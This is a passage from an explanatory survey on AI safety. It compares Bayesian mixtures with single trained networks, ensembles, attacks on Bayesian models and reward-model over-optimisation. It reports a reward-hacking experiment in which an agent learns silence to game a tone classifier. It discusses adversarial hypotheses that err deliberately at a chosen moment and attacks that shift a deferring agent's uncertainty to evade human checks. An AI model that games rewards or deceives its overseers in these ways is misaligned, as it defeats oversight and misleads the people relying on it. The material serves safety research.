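An experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was high when another program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

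With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and its empty replies received a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the penalty came at the beginning, because after a series of empty turns, more of them became likely under the base model too. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence but maintained it less reliably. When the conversations were longer and the total limit stayed the same, empty replies became more common at 20 nats and stayed about as common at 10. Limiting the average penalty per word is therefore a poor safeguard.

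Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat teacher in 85%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make an event certain even if the base model gives it a probability of only one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it.

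The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the claim that strategies for maximising reward are simple, because the silence it produced is simple for other reasons. The experiment also produced only a rude teacher, which is not a catastrophic outcome. The theorem applies to an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

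Their remedy is to replace the mixture with the conservative imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. As long as the true hypothesis is in its top set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would. The penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the penalty for departing from the person, and it rules out any action the person would never take. Sometimes the penalty is too large for every action, and the agent has to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. An agent that can't do anything radically unlike a human would also have to give up some things that only a superhuman agent could do.

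## Trained neural networks as single models, and what ensembles add

The cautious designs above keep a list of hypotheses with a posterior weight for each. Training a neural network normally produces a single set of parameters instead, which the developer uses for every prediction. This resembles the single-model rule, but a large network might contain many hypotheses and average them internally, which would have different consequences for safety.

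### Training as a search for one model

Poland and Hutter describe ordinary training with regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, as a search for the MDL hypothesis among the functions a network can express, except for a few kinds of regularisation that rest on a different theory. Predicting with the trained network alone is then static MDL. Paul Christiano draws the same analogy more loosely in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, comparing the search for a neural network to the search for a MAP estimate.

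The analogy isn't exact. Training starts from random parameters and takes many small steps, each of which lowers the error on some examples. It stops at a network that scores well but may not score best. The result depends both on how simple a network is and on how easily small steps lead to it, and nobody can calculate the second factor the way one can count the bits in a program.

If training resembles the single-model rule, Cohen's argument about coming first also applies to trained networks. An adversarial network has no influence unless training selects it, and then there is no other hypothesis to contradict it. But to be selected, the network only has to be easy for training to find, so proofs that compare description lengths or memory use don't apply directly. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, one participant points out that a good objective, prior and dataset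 don't rule this out, because adversarial parts of a system could manipulate an imperfect search.

### One network as a hidden average

Kirsch (2024) hypothesizes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that large networks average internally. Each layer adds up signals from many units, and many image networks also average over different parts of the picture. A wide network could then behave like an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions the developer averages. Kirsch calls this "implicit ensembling".

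There is a further reason to expect something like a mixture in language models, because a model that reads the opening of a text by an unknown author predicts best if it spreads probability over the kinds of author who might have written it. We can test whether it does this by Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. For example, a learner that gives equal weight to a fair coin and a coin with a 90% chance of heads predicts heads at 70%. It predicts heads at 75.7% after a head and 56.7% after a tail, and 0.7 × 75.7 + 0.3 × 56.7 is 70. If the tosses are exchangeable, their order must not affect its predictions either. In *Position*, a paper on AI agents, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that pretrained language models often violate both conditions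 when they learn from examples in their input. So these models may do something that resembles averaging, but they are not reliable Bayesian mixtures.

With an internal average, an adversarial part of the network with a small share of the average would have only a small effect on the output, unless several such parts erred together. The average would also hide disagreement among the parts. If they gave the same estimates as the earlier committee, nine at 1% and one at 90%, the network would output 9.9%, the same as if all ten had estimated 9.9%. A guardrail that relies on the highest estimate couldn't get the 90% from this output.

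Both accounts can be true of the same network. Training may select one program, and that program may itself be a mixture, like the universal machines that Cohen had to exclude from BoMAI's prior. The developer would then be nominally using the single-model rule but would not get its protection against teams.

### Why one training run gives no list of leading models

A top set requires the leading hypotheses, their weights and a separate prediction from each. Vanessa Kosoy has suggested several ways to get something similar from deep learning. A developer could train many networks from different random starting points, perhaps adding noise to the training steps. The developer could also train a second network to give the opposite answer on a given prediction, then compare how long the two networks took to train or how large their parameters are. If the opposing network is nearly as easy to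 train, the data don't determine which answer is right. Kosoy said she was still nowhere near a solution.

Repeated training mostly finds common networks and is likely to miss rare ones. Even if each run were an independent draw from the true posterior, a developer would need about 460 runs for a 99% chance of finding a hypothesis with 1% of the weight. The guardrail example above needed hypotheses with about one hundred-millionth of the weight, and finding one with the same probability would take about 460 million runs. Real runs are probably less varied than independent draws because they share their data, design and training method. Repeated training also doesn't give the posterior weight of each network it finds.

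Kosoy saw some hope in the fact that an adversarial hypothesis must work out both the correct prediction and the false one it will give, so any algorithm that finds the adversary has also, in a sense, found the truth. She thought it plausible that a learning method could exploit this, though she had no proof. Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to write such a method, because the learner has to search broadly enough not to miss the truth, while the adversary has to consider only a short list of hypotheses and may reach its conclusions by reasoning about the whole space.

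### When the average does worse than one network

A *Bayesian neural network* averages the predictions of many parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that averaging can make predictions worse on unfamiliar inputs, where it is supposed to help most because plausible settings should disagree.

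They sampled parameters with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single MAP network of the same design. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the Bayesian average classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

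The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which many pixels near the border are black in every image. These pixels have the value zero, so the parameters that multiply them never affect a prediction during training. The data give no information about those parameters, so their posterior stays equal to their prior. With the usual bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the MAP network sets each of them to zero, the most probable value, while the Bayesian network draws them at random from it.

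Now suppose noise lights up 100 border pixels to a value of 0.5, and that the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. In each sampled network, the signal reaching a unit in the first layer changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of:

0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5

The noise doesn't affect the MAP network's predictions. Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel the noise, because commonly used units pass on positive signals and block negative ones. With the noise, a unit that would otherwise receive exactly zero outputs about 0.2 on average. In linear regression, nothing blocks the negative signals, so the average prediction equals the MAP prediction.

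Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general version. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, the parameters that respond to changes in that sum keep their prior. This fits their tests, in which noise hurt the Bayesian networks most, while rotating or shifting the digits did little damage. With fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while the accuracy of a *deep ensemble* of ten MAP networks stayed above 90%. The deep ensemble avoids the problem because the untested parameters are close to zero in each of its members.

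The Bayesian networks became more accurate on most of the shifted data with a new prior that had very little variance in the directions in which the training inputs don't vary. They still did worse than MAP when the contrast changed. Concentrating the posterior more tightly on its best settings helped with some kinds of noise but only a little overall.

The posterior average fails here because the data don't distinguish between many of the hypotheses, and the average includes all of their untested predictions. This differs from the misspecification problems described earlier, because the class contains a good hypothesis and the MAP search finds it. The single MAP network does better because it ignores anything untested by default, which is right for noise but would be wrong if a lit border pixel were a warning light.

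The 2021 result comes from small networks. In practice, HMC can handle only networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters, so nobody can run the same comparison on a large language model. Papamarkou and colleagues describe a full posterior over such a model's parameters as out of reach.

### Attacks on Bayesian networks

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel slightly. For some years, researchers reported that Bayesian networks resisted such attacks without special training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found Bayesian networks significantly more robust than an ordinary network. But they had designed the attacks against the ordinary network, and an attacker who knows the target is Bayesian can design an attack for it.

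*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) re-examined four earlier papers with public code and traced the apparent robustness to errors in the tests. In all four, the code twice applied the function that turns scores into probabilities, which weakened the attack. Some attacks also averaged the directions that would fool each sampled network, when they should have looked for the direction that would fool the average prediction. In one case, a Bayesian network's reported accuracy under attack fell from 97% to 2% after the corrections.

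Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC and three faster approximations. The attacker knew each network completely and took 40 small steps towards the most damaging image. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range for MNIST and about 3% for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% |
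| MNIST | Bayesian, HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian, three approximations | 93.5–94.8% | 4.2–5.3% |

Random guessing would get 10%. Averaging over the posterior gave no noticeable protection, even with the closest available approximation.

A Bayesian network could still be useful if it became uncertain about attacked images and passed them to a human. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected clean images first 12.5%. Against an attack that also lowered the network's uncertainty, the CIFAR-10 networks scored about 20%. HMC did best, with 60% on MNIST, but scored only 41% on pictures of clothing.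 Even an attack that aimed only to cause mistakes often made the networks more certain about attacked images than clean ones.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes newer attacks that offer finer control. The attacker can choose a target for the average prediction, the stated uncertainty or the whole predictive distribution. The attacker then draws samples from the model, estimates which small change to the input would bring the prediction closer to the target, makes that change, and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. One example uses a linear model with coefficients of about −1 and 2. Changing the inputs by a distance of 0.5 can move its average prediction by about 1.1, more than the standard deviation of the noise.

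An agent that defers to a human when it is uncertain would be exposed to attacks that lower its uncertainty, making it act alone, and to attacks that raise it, making it ask about everything.

The defence that has held up best is to train on attacked examples. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds this into Bayes' rule by scoring each hypothesis on the worst change an attacker could make to each input. For linear regression, if the attacker can move the inputs a distance ε, the worst squared error is:

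(size of the ordinary error + ε × length of the coefficient vector)²

With coefficients −1 and 2, an ordinary error of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.52 instead of 0.25. The rule therefore prefers hypotheses with smaller coefficients, which an attacker can exploit less. It consistently made predictions more robust in the paper's experiments, which were mostly on linear regression. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) applies a related idea to Bayesian neural networks, training some only on attacked inputs and others on an even mix of attacked and clean ones. In one version, a separate network learns to generate the attacks. In both papers, the protection comes from modeling the attacker, not from averaging alone.

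### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Many proposals for safe deferral use disagreement among networks as a sign of ignorance. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that measured disagreement collapsed in their experiments with large Bayesian networks, sometimes even when there was little training data. This is the opposite of what we would expect, since a larger class of functions or a smaller dataset should leave more room for disagreement.

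Kirsch's explanation starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose individual networks' estimates of some danger scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The averages of groups of 16 networks scatter by 0.05, and those of groups of 64 by 0.025. The networks inside each group disagree as much as before, but anyone who compares only the group averages sees almost none of that disagreement. If a wide network is an implicit ensemble, comparing several wide networks hides disagreement in the same way.

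To test the idea, Kirsch trained 24 image networks on CIFAR-10, grouped them in different ways, and showed them photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten categories. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them about the house numbers fell sharply, and it gradually became less useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Single networks trained on MNIST also disagreed less with each other as Kirsch made them wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

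In the MNIST test, however, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. Disagreement fell on both kinds of image but still tended to be higher on the unfamiliar ones. An agent that asks for help above a fixed level of disagreement would therefore ask less often as its networks grew, even if disagreement still separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs well. The developer would have to reset the threshold for each network size, using examples known to be unfamiliar.

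Kirsch also split large image networks into varied sub-networks and recovered some of the missing disagreement. This supports the idea of a hidden average, but Kirsch notes that other explanations could fit the data. For example, one theory predicts that, under certain conditions, very wide networks all learn the same function whatever their starting point, which would also eliminate disagreement between them. The sub-networks also came from image classifiers, and nobody has extracted from a large language model a set of complete world-models that a guardrail could check one by one.

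### Several reward models instead of one

The choice between one model and several also comes up when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers with high predicted rewards. If this training goes too far, it leads to *over-optimisation*, where the language model gives answers that the reward model overrates, and the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality falls.

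An ensemble of reward models can help because an answer that exploits a flaw in one model may get an ordinary score from the others. Averaging the scores dilutes the flaw. Using the lowest score is more cautious, much as a guardrail over leading hypotheses uses the highest estimate of harm. The gain depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of k models then has a standard deviation of:

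√( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

As k grows, this falls towards √ρ and no further. To see what it means for over-optimisation, take 1,000 answers of equal true quality and choose the one with the highest average score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chosen answer looks better than it is by about this much:

| Correlation between the models' errors | One model | Average of 5 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
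| 0 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The reward models in an ensemble often have much in common, since a developer may build them all from the same pretrained language model and train them on the same human comparisons. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, every model can learn the same preference. Both the lowest score and the average will then be too high for such answers. The models will also agree, so checking for disagreement won't reveal the error.

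Simeone and Romano point out that the usual penalty for moving away from the base model makes the training objective a form of generalised Bayesian learning, with the base model in the role of the prior. At the optimum:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(λ × reward)

Here λ sets how strongly the reward counts. At λ = 2, an answer that every reward model overrates by 3 points gains a factor of e⁶, or about 400, over an equally good answer that they rate correctly. Adding reward models with the same error leaves this factor unchanged. A smaller λ reduces it, but also reduces how much is learned from the correct scores. To find shared errors, a developer needs new judgements from people who don't make those errors.

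### Bayesian reasoning outside the network

Papamarkou and colleagues propose leaving the language models as they are and putting Bayesian reasoning in the controller, the program that directs them. Many AI agents already consist of several models and tools, with a controller that decides which to use, when to stop and when to ask a person. The controller needs probabilities for only a few things, such as whether a piece of code works or how reliable a tool is, so it can often calculate them exactly or nearly exactly.

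They also argue that a language model's next-word probabilities don't measure how well grounded the agent's decision is. The model can spread probability over many next words because the answer it favors can be phrased in many ways. It can also give one word a very high probability when the agent has no good grounds for its decision.

One of their examples is an agent that writes code. The controller estimates the probability that the code will pass its tests and updates it after each report from another model. Suppose it starts at 60%, and a safety checker gives a warning for 60% of bad code and 10% of good code. A warning lowers the probability to 20%, and a clean report raises it to 77%. If releasing bad code would cost 20 and running the full tests costs 1, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 5%. After a clean report that chance is still 23%, so the controller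 would run the tests.

The main weakness of the scheme is that the reports may not be independent. If two checkers rely on the same language model and the second repeats the first one's warning, a controller that counts both lowers the probability from 20% to 4% without any new evidence. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend giving such reports less weight, modelling how they depend on one another, recalibrating against measured results and passing fragile decisions to a person. They accept that current agents work well with prompts and fixed workflows, and that there is little evidence so far that the lack of explicit probabilities limits them. They expect this lack to matter more as tasks get longer and the stakes rise. Their examples are sketches of possible designs, so the case for the controller still rests mostly on argument.

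A safety advantage of such a controller is that people can read its few hypotheses and add others, including that one of the models is unreliable. But its only evidence is what the models report. If all the agents run on one language model and that model deliberately gives a false answer, the controller may receive the same false answer from every agent.

### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

The experiments in this section test three kinds of failure: inputs that differ from the training data, inputs that an outside attacker has altered, and disagreement that is too low to give a warning. None of them includes a network that predicts well until a chosen moment and then errs on purpose, so they are evidence about adversarial hypotheses only by analogy.

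The analogy is closest for untested behaviour. Izmailov's sampled networks agree on the training data and differ on inputs those data don't cover, which is also where an adversarial hypothesis would differ from the truth. But the sampled networks differ at random, while an adversary would choose when to be wrong. A deep ensemble's good performance on noisy images is therefore little evidence of whether its members would catch a deliberate error.

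Whether an ensemble would protect against adversarial networks depends on how often training produces them and whether it produces them together. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing one, and an agent asks for help whenever its ten networks disagree. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten networks are adversarial is one in ten billion. If the shared data or training method is the cause, so that either all the networks are adversarial or none are, the chance is still 10%. The shared errors that limit ordinary ensembles give some reason to worry about the second case, but these experiments don't measure how strongly deliberate errors would be correlated.

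Even long testing of a single network is no substitute for comparing it with others. It takes about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million uses, and a failure triggered by a signal missing from every test will never appear in testing. ARC, an alignment research organisation, is working on a different approach, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the network's parameters, without needing an example of it, and then train the network to lower that estimate. This would suit a developer who has only one model, but it needs estimators that work on a wide range of networks, which ARC still has to develop.
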